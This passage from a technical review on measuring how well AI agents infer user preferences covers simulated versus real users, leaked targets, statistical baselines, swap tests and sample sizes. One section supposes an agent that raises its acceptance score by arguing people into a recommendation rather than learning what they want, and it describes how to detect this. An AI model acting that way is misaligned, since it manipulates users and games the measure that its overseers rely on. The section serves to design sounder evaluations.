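| Li and colleagues (PrefDisco) | Preferences about an explanation | Answers to questions; rated fit | A generic answer | Errors in the ratings |
| Saracay and colleagues | The features of one target item | Replies as preferences form; the user picks the target | Random or popular items, at most 1% | Assumptions about which features users need help with |
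| Kim and colleagues | Aversion to risk and disappointment | Up to 125 past choices; distance from the best division | The same LLM with no choices | A default that already suits some customers |
| Hao and colleagues | About 43 preferences per user | Corrections and reactions; problems solved and user's effort | The same LLM with no memory, 54.3% | Skill at solving the problems |
| Li and colleagues (PrefIx) | One of 31 preferences about how to work | Hints in earlier interactions; rated fit | The same LLM with no earlier interactions | The instruction to infer preferences |
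| Dey and colleagues | Whether a remembered preference still holds | Remarks over several sessions; acceptable strategy | None, but always checking would score 67% | A fixed habit of caution or of acting |

Most of these scores combine what the agent learned with how well it acted. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) separates the two for an agent that learns which of several tools each user prefers. It measures the total loss from the agent's poor choices while it is learning, its accuracy on new requests afterwards, and how often the tool it believes is the user's favourite actually is. An agent with a high score on the last measure and a low one on new requests has learned the preference but isn't using it well.

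## Do results with simulated users hold for real people?

Most of the tests described so far used simulated users, so the tester knew the user's true preference and could repeat the same encounter with a different agent. Simulation is also cheaper than testing with people. In *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation*, Zhang and Balog (2020) argued that human testing takes so much time and money that it holds back progress. They compared three recommenders and reported that scores from simulated users could correlate highly with human judgements. The simulated user is now usually an LLM, which makes the conversations more natural but can also make the results misleading in new ways.

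### Users who give the answer away

Many recommendation tests assign the simulated user a target, such as a film, and count a success when the agent recommends it. The LLM playing the user needs information about the target to answer questions, so it may name it. Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024), in *How Reliable is Your Simulator?*, checked for this in iEvaLM, a test in which each simulated conversation continues a recorded one between people. They found that the film's title sometimes leaked in the recording and sometimes in the simulated user's replies. The table shows how often each system's top recommendation was the target on one dataset, before and after they excluded successes that followed a leak.

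| System | All successes | Without leaked successes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 22.0% | 4.4% |
| UniCRS | 21.9% | 2.9% |
| KBRD | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| BARCOR | 3.2% | 3.2% |

The leaks affected the ranking as well as the scores. UniCRS scored about seven times as high as BARCOR with the leaks included, but slightly lower than BARCOR once they were removed. Removing them probably overcorrects, because a system might have found some of the leaked films anyway. Zhu and colleagues also found that a large share of the successes came on the first turn, before the simulated user had said anything, so those successes can't be evidence that a system learned from the user's replies.

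To remedy this, they told the simulated user only the target's attributes, such as its genre, and not its title. But a list of attributes can also give the target away. *Stop Playing the Guessing Game!* (2024) argues that when simulated users have a fixed target, the conversation becomes a simple guessing game, which is a poor test of how well an agent draws out preferences. The paper proposes simulated users without a target.

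*VitaBench 2.0* (2026) withholds the preferences from the simulated user so that it can't reveal them, but this also means it can't react to a good or bad recommendation, and the agent has to find its evidence elsewhere. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) lets the simulated user accept, reject and correct things but forbids statements such as "I prefer X". Fixed rules and a second LLM check the messages, and a later audit of all the runs found no leaks. *AcCoRD* uses a similar check and has the LLM rewrite an unsuitable reply up to five times.

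### Users who know or want more than the tester intended

Checking a simulated user's messages for leaks doesn't show whether it is acting on the right information. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told LLMs to play people who had never heard of certain real but obscure products, ingredients and organisations. They paired each real item with an invented one with a similar name, such as psyllium husk and "Psyllyer humb". The simulated people rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than the invented ones paired with them. The gap appeared in all five models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5.

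Asking the simulated people what they knew didn't reveal the problem. In a separate test of two of the models, the simulated people never claimed to recognise an item they had been told was unfamiliar. The invented names may have sounded less plausible than the real ones, which could explain part of the gap. Even so, when an agent recommends a well-regarded product, a simulated user may respond more warmly than a real person who hasn't heard of it.

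A simulated user can also acquire preferences that nobody assigned. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) gave eight LLMs a preference about risk and then offered them unrelated choices, such as a plain or an eye-catching ringtone. The instruction shifted these choices in all eight models, and the effect lasted at least ten turns. This weakens the main advantage of simulation, because the tester knows the preference in the prompt but not everything else the simulated user will act on. A Bayesian reference that treats the other choices as unrelated would then use the wrong likelihoods.

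Kim and Park (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, found a similar problem in simulations of people browsing recommendations. Raising a simulated user's activity level, which should only have made them browse longer, also made them choose items that didn't suit their tastes. Their satisfaction scores rose with the number of pages they viewed, so a recommender could score better just by getting more active users.

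### Agents and users built on the same model

Suppose a test describes a user only as a student, and the LLM playing the user prefers the cheapest flight in 90% of runs. An agent built on the same LLM may make the same assumption about students. If it recommends the cheapest flight to all of them, it will be right 90% of the time without learning anything. If only 60% of real students prefer the cheapest flight, it will be right for 60% of them.

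It is hard to measure how often this happens. *GAUGE* (2026) tested an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on retail tasks. Its average reward was 0.32 when the same model played the user and 0.21 when GPT-5.4 did. The agent may have benefited from sharing a model with the user, but GPT-5.4 may also play a more difficult customer. Separating these explanations requires testing at least two agents with each of at least two simulated users.

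*Claw-Eval* (2026) comes closer to this design. It tested three agents while Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took turns as the user and the judge. When GPT-5.4 replaced Claude in those roles, the GPT-5.4 agent lost 13.1 points and the other two lost 25.0 on average, which suggests that a shared model helped. But when Gemini played them, the Gemini agent lost 7.9 points and the others lost 5.2 each. Claude Opus 4.6 came first in all three settings. The user and the judge changed together, so these results don't show which caused the differences.

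*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on retail tasks from τ-bench. The agent succeeded 67.8% of the time when GPT-4o also played the user and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, so sharing a model gave it no obvious advantage. BED-LLM's lead on film preferences didn't depend on a shared model either. But retail tasks depend little on taste, so assumptions shared by the agent and the simulated user may matter more in tests of preference inference.

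### A ceiling set by people's inconsistency

A simulated user can follow its assigned preference every time, but people don't always make the same choice twice. Suppose people choose between two flights, face the same choice again later and repeat their first answer 80% of the time. Assume that their preferences haven't changed, that the two choices are independent and that they pick the flight they prefer with the same probability p each time. They repeat themselves if they pick the preferred flight twice or the other one twice:

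p² + (1 − p)² = 0.8

The solution is p = 0.887. An agent that knew everyone's preferences perfectly would therefore predict only 89% of individual choices.

The ceiling is lower if people are inconsistent on only some of their choices. People who are certain about 60% of their choices and toss a coin for the rest also repeat themselves 80% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5). But nobody can predict a coin toss more than half the time, so the best possible score is 80%. A repeat rate of 80% therefore puts the ceiling between 80% and 89%, depending on how the inconsistency is spread across choices.

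An agent can score lower with real people than with simulated users even if it infers their preferences equally well, because people don't always choose the option they prefer. Suppose an agent correctly identifies the preferred flight 90% of the time. It scores 90% with simulated users who never make mistakes. With people who choose their preferred flight 88.7% of the time, it scores 0.9 × 0.887 + 0.1 × 0.113, or about 81%.

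Testers can estimate the ceiling by giving people some of the choices twice. The estimate will be too high if people remember their first answers and try to be consistent, and too low if their preferences have changed in the meantime.

Two kinds of feedback from the same person can also disagree. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, had 30 people rate LLM-written summaries for an assigned audience and then edit them. People should make fewer changes to a summary they consider suitable, but the correlation between the rating and how much of the meaning remained after editing was only 0.37. The correlation may be low partly because similarity in meaning was measured automatically. Still, an agent that learned to predict the edits perfectly could predict the ratings poorly.

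### Agents that change what people want

If a test scores an agent by how often people accept its recommendations, the agent can score well by persuading them. Suppose half of travellers prefer a direct flight and half prefer a cheaper one with a stop. One agent works out what each traveller wants, and 80% accept its recommendation. Another recommends the direct flight to everyone and argues for it. Its recommendation is accepted by 95% of those who already wanted a direct flight and 65% of those who didn't, so its acceptance rate is also 80%.

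Asking travellers about their preferences before they meet the agent would show the difference, because the second agent's recommendations would match only half of the answers. But a change of mind isn't always a sign of manipulation. CoShop's users, for example, form preferences when the agent explains something they didn't know. A test could give a comparison group the same facts without a recommendation, then ask both groups again some time later. If only the travellers who met the agent have switched to direct flights, its arguments probably changed their minds. This test needs real people, because how easily simulated users change their minds depends on the LLM and its prompt.

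An experiment with real people shows that acceptance is hard to interpret. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), 344 people negotiated the sale of a web domain in pairs, one as the buyer and the other as the seller. In one group, after each pair reached a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed both sides privately and proposed a revised version, which took effect only if both accepted it. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). People in this group rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in a group that kept its original deals.

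The LLM may have discovered what each side wanted, but the acceptance rate is weak evidence of that. Its proposals left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs. Most added practical terms, such as when to pay (70 pairs) and how to transfer the domain (65 pairs), which might suit almost any buyer and seller. Testing a standard proposal written without the interviews could have shown how much the interviews contributed.

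The interviewer could also suggest terms, so some of the wishes it satisfied may have come from its own suggestions. But people didn't agree to everything, and only 23% of those who took a position on the least popular kind of term wanted it. Because the other group had no interview, Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that the extra attention, a desire to please the researchers or the "win-win" framing could explain part of the rise in satisfaction.

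Preferences can shift during a negotiation even when no LLM is involved. Yang and Nyarko describe a 1997 experiment in which software calculated better deals from preferences people had stated beforehand. Participants found the suggestions unattractive because their preferences had changed while bargaining. A test that scored an agent against the original preferences would have penalised it for noticing the change.

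### The same agents with simulated and real users

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these comparisons. They had 451 people and 31 LLMs bring the same 165 τ-bench tasks to the same customer-service agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose LLMs, up to 77.8% of the time.

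The simulated users made the agent's job easier by being polite, cooperative and quick to supply details. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. A score for how closely a simulated user resembles people combines such differences with success rates and satisfaction ratings. The best LLM scored 76.0 out of 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, so 92.7 is a more realistic target than 100.

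An agent's average success rate can be similar with simulated users and real people even when its success rates on some groups of tasks differ more. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 retail tasks that a GPT-4o agent had tried five times each with simulated users. They picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the agent's average success rate with simulated users was 50%. With people in the United States, it was 45.2%. But on the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

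Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers selected the tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably just difficult. Task selection can't explain the differences between groups of people, because they all did tasks from the same set. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Results with simulated users also predicted results with the second group less accurately.

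A tester who only wants to know which agent is better may not need accurate success rates, as long as the ranking is right. *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well LLMs help people manage emotions, found that the rankings from two simulated users agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.93) than with a human ranking (0.82 and 0.70). Some models moved several places between the simulated and human rankings.

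Other tests found less agreement. In *KnowSim* (2026), which studies whether assistants give people the right amount of information, correlations between simulated and human results ranged from 0.08 to 0.49, depending on the task and the measure. Simulated users can also disagree with each other. *UserSimCRS v2* (2025) reports that one simulated user ranked a film recommender last for satisfaction and another ranked the same recommender first.

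Simulated users may fail to distinguish better agents from worse ones because they are too easily satisfied. In an example from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), a user asked for a package for a YouTube channel, including a logo and a banner. The simulated user gave similar approval to an agent that delivered image files and to one that supplied only prompts for making them.

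Gröner and Chiou tested two ways for GPT-4o to infer a user's writing style from edits. When GPT-4o also played the user, both methods beat a version without personalisation after a single edit. With people, one method showed no significant improvement over ten summaries. The other did improve, but only eight people used it, and they all seemed to cut sentences and rewrite little. A user who makes fewer edits because they are tired can also look like one whose preferences the system has learned.

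In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained small assistants with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. An assistant trained with an LLM playing the user earned higher rewards in simulation, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 51% of the time. Training with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages raised this to 58%. Using a larger LLM to play the user didn't help.

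Before any people took part, the first assistant's scores dropped sharply when the researchers paired it with the simulated user from the other training run, while the second assistant did well with both. Testing an agent with an unfamiliar simulated user can therefore reveal that it has adapted to the quirks of the one it trained with. *ConvApparel* (2026) applies the same idea to simulated users, checking whether they react as people do to kinds of agent behaviour they haven't encountered before.

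In most of these human studies, as in simulation, the participants were playing a part. The customers in both τ-bench studies had assigned goals, and the editors in the writing study had assigned audiences. The results show how people phrase requests and respond to mistakes, but they are weaker evidence of how well an agent can infer preferences that people actually hold. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. For tests of preference inference, at least some of those people should act on their own preferences.

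## How can a test tell learning from luck?

A test has to separately measure what the agent believes about the user, whether it acts on that belief, and how well it would have done without any feedback. This is easiest with simulated users, because the tester decides what they want, but some of the method works with real people.

### Building a test with a known answer

The tester first fixes the list of types, how common each type is, and how each responds to anything the agent might do. The tester can then calculate the Bayesian reference after every piece of feedback. The tester should also tell the agent how common the types are. Otherwise the agent may differ from the reference only because it started with a different prior.

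TERMS-Bench comes close to this design. Zhang and colleagues also give every agent the same opponents and the same random numbers, so differences in the results come from the agents.

The types also need to differ in which option suits them best. An agent that ignores every traveller succeeds 87.5% of the time with the booking described earlier, which suits seven of eight types, but only 12.5% of the time if each of eight bookings suits just one type. A tester using existing questions can filter out the easy ones. *PRIME* (2025), a study of personalised LLMs, gave two small LLMs each question without the user's history and kept only the questions they usually got wrong. Some easy questions survive the filter because the models were unlucky, so the tester should measure the no-feedback baseline again on the remaining questions.

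That baseline should be the best policy that ignores the user. *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations* (Yang, Yen and colleagues, 2025) compared shopping agents with a program that recommended random products and one that recommended the highest-rated product. An agent could beat both just by knowing what most customers want. The paper's perfect-knowledge baseline was Claude Sonnet 4 with a full description of the customer. But Claude had to guess from that description how two other LLMs had scored the products for that customer. A program that looked up the scores would give the true maximum.

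It also helps to check that an agent could succeed at all. Yang and colleagues wrote sensible questions by hand for one customer. Given the answers, the agent found the best product, whereas without them it had consistently chosen one that scored 37.5 points lower out of 100.

### Beliefs before actions, then new options

The tester should record the agent's belief before each action and compare it with the reference. If the agent reports its belief after deciding, as in TERMS-Bench, it may just be justifying its decision. Asking in a side branch of the conversation, as Qiu and colleagues did, keeps the question from influencing what the agent does next.

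After the feedback, the agent should choose among options the user has never reacted to. An assistant that remembers a customer liking one tent can recommend that tent again. To choose a sleeping bag, it must have learned something more general, such as that the customer wants light equipment. Lin and colleagues used new sets of flights for this purpose.

Yang and colleagues tested the same thing over ten shopping sessions. In one version, the customer stayed the same but wanted a different kind of product each time. Leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, learned from the customer's answers within a session but generally didn't improve from one session to the next. A tester who saw only single sessions would have missed this. But only some preferences carry over between products. A plant-based diet matters for both rice dishes and snacks, while curly hair matters for neither.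 The fairest comparison is therefore with a reference that learns everything the earlier sessions could reveal.

### Swapping users and swapping feedback

To find out whether the feedback caused the agent's choices, the tester has to change the user or the feedback and see whether the choices change. Good scores and accurate beliefs alone don't prove that it did.

In a *user swap*, the agent gets the same options but a new user who wants something different. A learner changes its recommendation to suit the new user instead of repeating it as a lucky agent would. The two users should look alike until they give feedback. Otherwise an agent could pass by relying on some other difference between them, like the earlier one that recommended quick flights to all Monday travellers. The test should also include pairs of users who want the same thing, to catch agents that change their recommendations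 at random.

In a *feedback swap*, the agent serves the original user but receives another user's feedback. Suppose the usual booking suits seven of the eight types and an alternative suits only the eighth. A perfect learner normally succeeds 100% of the time. With feedback from a randomly chosen different type, it makes the booking that suits that type and succeeds 75% of the time. An agent that always makes the usual booking succeeds 87.5% of the time in both cases. During the swap, the learner does worse than this agent because the feedback misleads it.

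In a conversation, the tester can have a second simulated user answer the agent's questions, then score the recommendation against the first user's preferences. Answers pasted in from another user may not fit the questions. If the feedback is a written record, the tester can replace it, but should keep everything except its meaning as similar as possible. *MetaShare* (2026), a study of agents that learn from records of past failures, shuffled which explanation went with which result but kept the position, heading, format and number of entries the same. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) used feedback from the same step of another episode, which kept each message's frequency the same.

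Swapping the feedback can also test whether it helps during training. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) trained an agent on users' reactions to its messages. The benefit disappeared when these were replaced with random reactions or reactions from a neighbouring turn, although this was a single training run.

A large drop after a swap is easy to misread. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that summarises a user's history for an unchanged LLM. The model sorted news articles into 15 categories using six articles from the user's history. The table gives its accuracy with different histories.

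| History the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, chosen to match in category and content | 78.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, after training with histories | 74.5% |
| None, after training without histories | 77.1% |

Using the user's own history improved performance by only 2.3 percentage points over a model that had learned to work without one. Replacing that history with a random user's lowered performance by 10.1 points, but most of that drop came from the harm done by an unsuitable history. Removing the history from a model trained to expect it lowered performance by 4.8 points, which also exaggerated the benefit. A no-feedback baseline should therefore be a policy designed to work without feedback.

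Topic explained much of the effect. When the model saw only the six category labels, without any text, the gap between the user's own history and a random user's was 8.7 points, or 86% of the original gap. Knowing a user's topics is knowing something about that user, but much less than a reader might infer from the 10.1-point drop.

The model may also have recognised people from its training. In a separate experiment, using a user's own history instead of a similar user's raised the score by 3.2 points for users in the training data. For new users the gain was only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. The final test should therefore use new users.

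Comparing two very similar users can hide real learning, because both may want the same thing. People who seem alike but want different things are hard to find in real data, but a tester can create them as simulated users.

The last check is to give the agent the correct belief about its opponent's type, as Zhang and colleagues did in TERMS-Bench. If the agent's score improves, it was struggling to infer the type. If the score was low and doesn't improve, the agent is struggling to turn a belief into a decision.

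### How much of the possible gain did the agent capture?

A success rate is easier to interpret when it takes both baselines into account:

chance-corrected score = (agent − no-feedback baseline) ÷ (perfect-knowledge baseline − no-feedback baseline)

If the agent succeeds 94% of the time and the baselines are 87.5% and 100%, it scores 6.5 ÷ 12.5 = 52%, or just over half of the improvement that feedback could add. An agent that ignores feedback scores 0 at best, and one that feedback misleads can score below 0.

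The perfect-knowledge baseline is a fair maximum only if an agent could learn everything that matters to the decision from the feedback. In Qiu and colleagues' flight task, the best version of Gemma was right 76% of the time and the Bayesian reference 81%. With guessing (33%) as the no-feedback baseline, Gemma achieved 64% of the possible improvement if the maximum is perfect knowledge, but 90% if it is the Bayesian reference. The 90% figure better measures how well Gemma learned, because it counts only the improvement possible from the user's five choices.

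The no-feedback baseline matters just as much. Cupiał and colleagues use a similar formula but compare the final success rate with the first attempt. On their maths problems, models' success rate rose from about 24% on the first attempt to 60.5% after up to ten attempts with the best feedback, which gives a score of 48%. Retrying without feedback reached 43.9%, and using that as the baseline lowers the score to 30%.

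Economists correct for easy success in a similar way. Some theories predict only that the outcome will fall somewhere within a set, so a theory that allows almost anything is almost always right. Selten, in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success* (1991), studied the measure

m = r − a

where r is the share of correct predictions and a is the share of all possible outcomes that the theory allows. A theory that is right 94% of the time but allows 87.5% of outcomes scores only 0.065. Dividing this by 1 − a, the most it could have scored, gives 0.52 again. But a treats every outcome as equally likely, so it corrects for random guessing and not for knowing what most people want. The no-feedback baseline corrects for both.

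In *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, the economist Stephen Bronars (1987) asked how often random purchases would fail a test of rational choice. Flights give a simpler example. Suppose a traveller chooses between A and B, B and C, and A and C by tossing a coin each time. Only two of the eight possible patterns of choices are contradictory, so the test detects random choice 25% of the time. With four flights and all six pairs, the figure rises to 62.5%. A tester can check a benchmark the same way, by running an agent that has learned nothing and seeing how often it passes.

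The chance-corrected score becomes unstable when the baselines are close together. The table shows the margin of error for an agent that captured 52% of the possible gain in a test on 200 users.

| No-feedback baseline | Perfect-knowledge baseline | Agent's success rate | Score, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 100% | 58% | 52% ± 8 points |
| 87.5% | 100% | 94% | 52% ± 26 points |
| 98% | 100% | 99% | 52% ± 68 points |

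The score can exceed 100%. In the 2012 negotiation study by Baarslag and colleagues, perfect knowledge added so little against one opponent that Agent X's imperfect model would score 164%. When the baselines are this close, it is better to report the raw scores and test the agent on harder decisions.

### How many users does the test need?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the size of a test. For two agents that meet separate groups of users, it becomes

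users per agent = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are their success rates. The 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its *power*) and a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist. For success rates of 94% and 87.5%, the result is 308 users per agent.

Changing the design can reduce this number a lot.

| Comparison | Users needed |
|---|---|
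| 94% against 87.5%, with separate users | 308 per agent |
| The same rates and the same users; the better agent succeeds alone with 9.5% of them and fails alone with 3% | about 225 |
| The same rates and the same users; the better agent never fails alone | about 113 |
| 94% against a calculated baseline of exactly 87.5% | about 170 |
| 58% against a calculated baseline of exactly 12.5% | 9 |

The agents in the last two rows have both captured 52% of the possible gain, but one test needs about 170 users to tell learning from luck and the other needs nine. In the nine-user test, an agent that only guesses gets four or more users right 1.8% of the time, while an agent with a 58% success rate does so 88% of the time. If each option suits only one of the eight types, the probability of guessing right on the first try with two different users is 1.6% (1/8 × 1/8). With the popular booking, it took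 23 successes in a row for the probability of doing that well by luck to fall below 5%.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing LLMs, calculates sample sizes and adjusts the threshold when a test compares many agents.

These figures are numbers of users, not decisions. If 50 users each make ten decisions, and the results of any two decisions by the same user have a correlation of 0.5, the 500 decisions carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error (the usual measure of a score's uncertainty) three times as large on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the standard errors reported for LLM evaluations are typically 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half what it should be, a "95%" interval contains the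 true value about 67% of the time.

Repeating the same encounter helps less than adding users. In an example from Miller, where questions vary evenly in difficulty, asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third. More repeats can reduce it by at most two-thirds, while adding enough questions can bring it as close to zero as needed.

### Cancelling out luck

Two agents may get different results because one met easier users. Giving both the same users removes much of this luck. In a simulation, the tester can also reuse the *seed*, the number that determines all the program's random events. The variance of the difference between the agents' average scores is then

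variance with separate seeds − (2 ÷ n) × covariance of their scores

where n is the number of seeds. The covariance is positive if the agents tend to do well on the same seeds. If it is zero, pairing makes no difference, and if it is negative, pairing makes the comparison less precise.

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) tested pairing seeds in a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income. Over 22 seeds, the correlation between paired results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one version, the policy reduced a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The paired 95% interval excluded zero, running from a reduction of 0.027 to one of 0.052. Treating the same runs as independent gave an interval that included zero, from a reduction of 0.097 to an increase of 0.018.

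Pairing can fail in a negotiation if one agent makes an extra offer, because the program may then use up a random number that would otherwise have determined the buyer's next limit. Using separate sequences of random numbers for limits, reactions and wording helps keep the encounters comparable.

In poker, too, a weak player can win with good cards. In duplicate poker, the players replay the same deals with their positions reversed, so each gets the good cards once. Similarly, in a bargaining test, each agent can play both the buyer and the seller with the same pair of limits.

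*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) goes further by adjusting each result for the luck in it. Suppose a seller is equally likely to meet a buyer with a limit of $80 or $150. The seller earns $10 from the first and $50 from the second, an average of $30. Before the test, the tester estimates that a typical seller would earn $15 and $60, an average of $37.50. Meeting the $150 buyer is therefore worth about $22.50 of good luck, which the tester subtracts from the result. Meeting the $80 buyer is equally bad luck, so the tester adds $22.50. The adjusted profits are $27.50 and $32.50, which still average $30 but differ by $5 instead of $40.

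Poor estimates make the method less effective, but the adjustments still average zero because the tester knows the probability of meeting each buyer. AIVAT also adjusts for a player's random choices, if the tester knows that player's strategy, and averages over the private cards the player could have held. In a bargaining test with a scripted opponent, the tester knows the opponent's strategy exactly.

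In a two-player form of Texas hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation of the result per hand from 26.0 chips to 8.1, so it needs only about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. Burch and colleagues describe an 80,000-hand match in which the poker program Claudico lost to professionals by a margin that players consider huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) reports that researchers have since used these methods to evaluate the poker programs DeepStack and Pluribus.

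### Reading the results

The table shows what four invented agents might score in a test with eight equally common types. Each option suits only one type, and the feedback can identify the type. Belief error is the total variation distance between the agent's beliefs and the reference.

| Measure | Learns and uses it | Ignores the user | Learns but doesn't use it | Can't infer but could use a belief |
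|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief error | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Success on new options | 93% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Chance-corrected score | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recommendation changes when a user who wants something else replaces the first | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Success with another type's feedback | 1% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Success with the correct belief supplied | 95% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 95% |

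Three of the agents have the same success rate for different reasons. One needs better inference, one needs to act on what it has already inferred, and one needs both. A developer would not be able to tell from the success rates alone which problem to work on.

Before using the test on an LLM, the tester should run it on programs whose behaviour is known, such as one that follows Bayes' rule and one that always makes the same choice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes similar checks, such as comparing two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. *Less Is Personal* (2026), which tests personalisation by replacing parts of a user's profile, also checks whether its method of matching users could by itself create an apparent effect.

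### When only real users are available

With real people, the tester doesn't know the true type or exactly how each type would respond, and so can't calculate the Bayesian reference or score beliefs against the truth. The best substitute is to score the agent's predictions of the same person's later decisions. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) had an LLM interview people about their preferences, then scored how well a model predicted decisions those people had made separately. If the agent gives a probability for each option, a tester can use the scoring rules described earlier.

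The tester can still use the no-feedback baseline, test on new options, make paired comparisons and count users instead of decisions. The rate at which people repeat their own choices can replace the perfect-knowledge baseline as the ceiling.

Some people may not have a stable preference for an agent to learn. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, developed a test that treats a person's choices as random unless they are consistent enough to show otherwise. If someone's choices look random, an agent's failure to predict them is weak evidence that it learns badly.

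The feedback swap also works with real people. Each person can see two recommendations, one based on their own feedback and one on a similar user's, without knowing which is which. If the agent has learned nothing specific to them, they should prefer the one based on their own feedback about half the time. Detecting a true preference rate of 60% with 80% power takes about 194 people. The people should judge, because LLMs may be poor substitutes. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four LLM judges did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer when predicting whether users would be satisfied with personalised research reports.

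The tester can't give the agent the correct belief about a real user, but can give it the user's own description of what they want. If the recommendations improve, the agent had missed something it could use. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because the description may leave out what the user cares about most.
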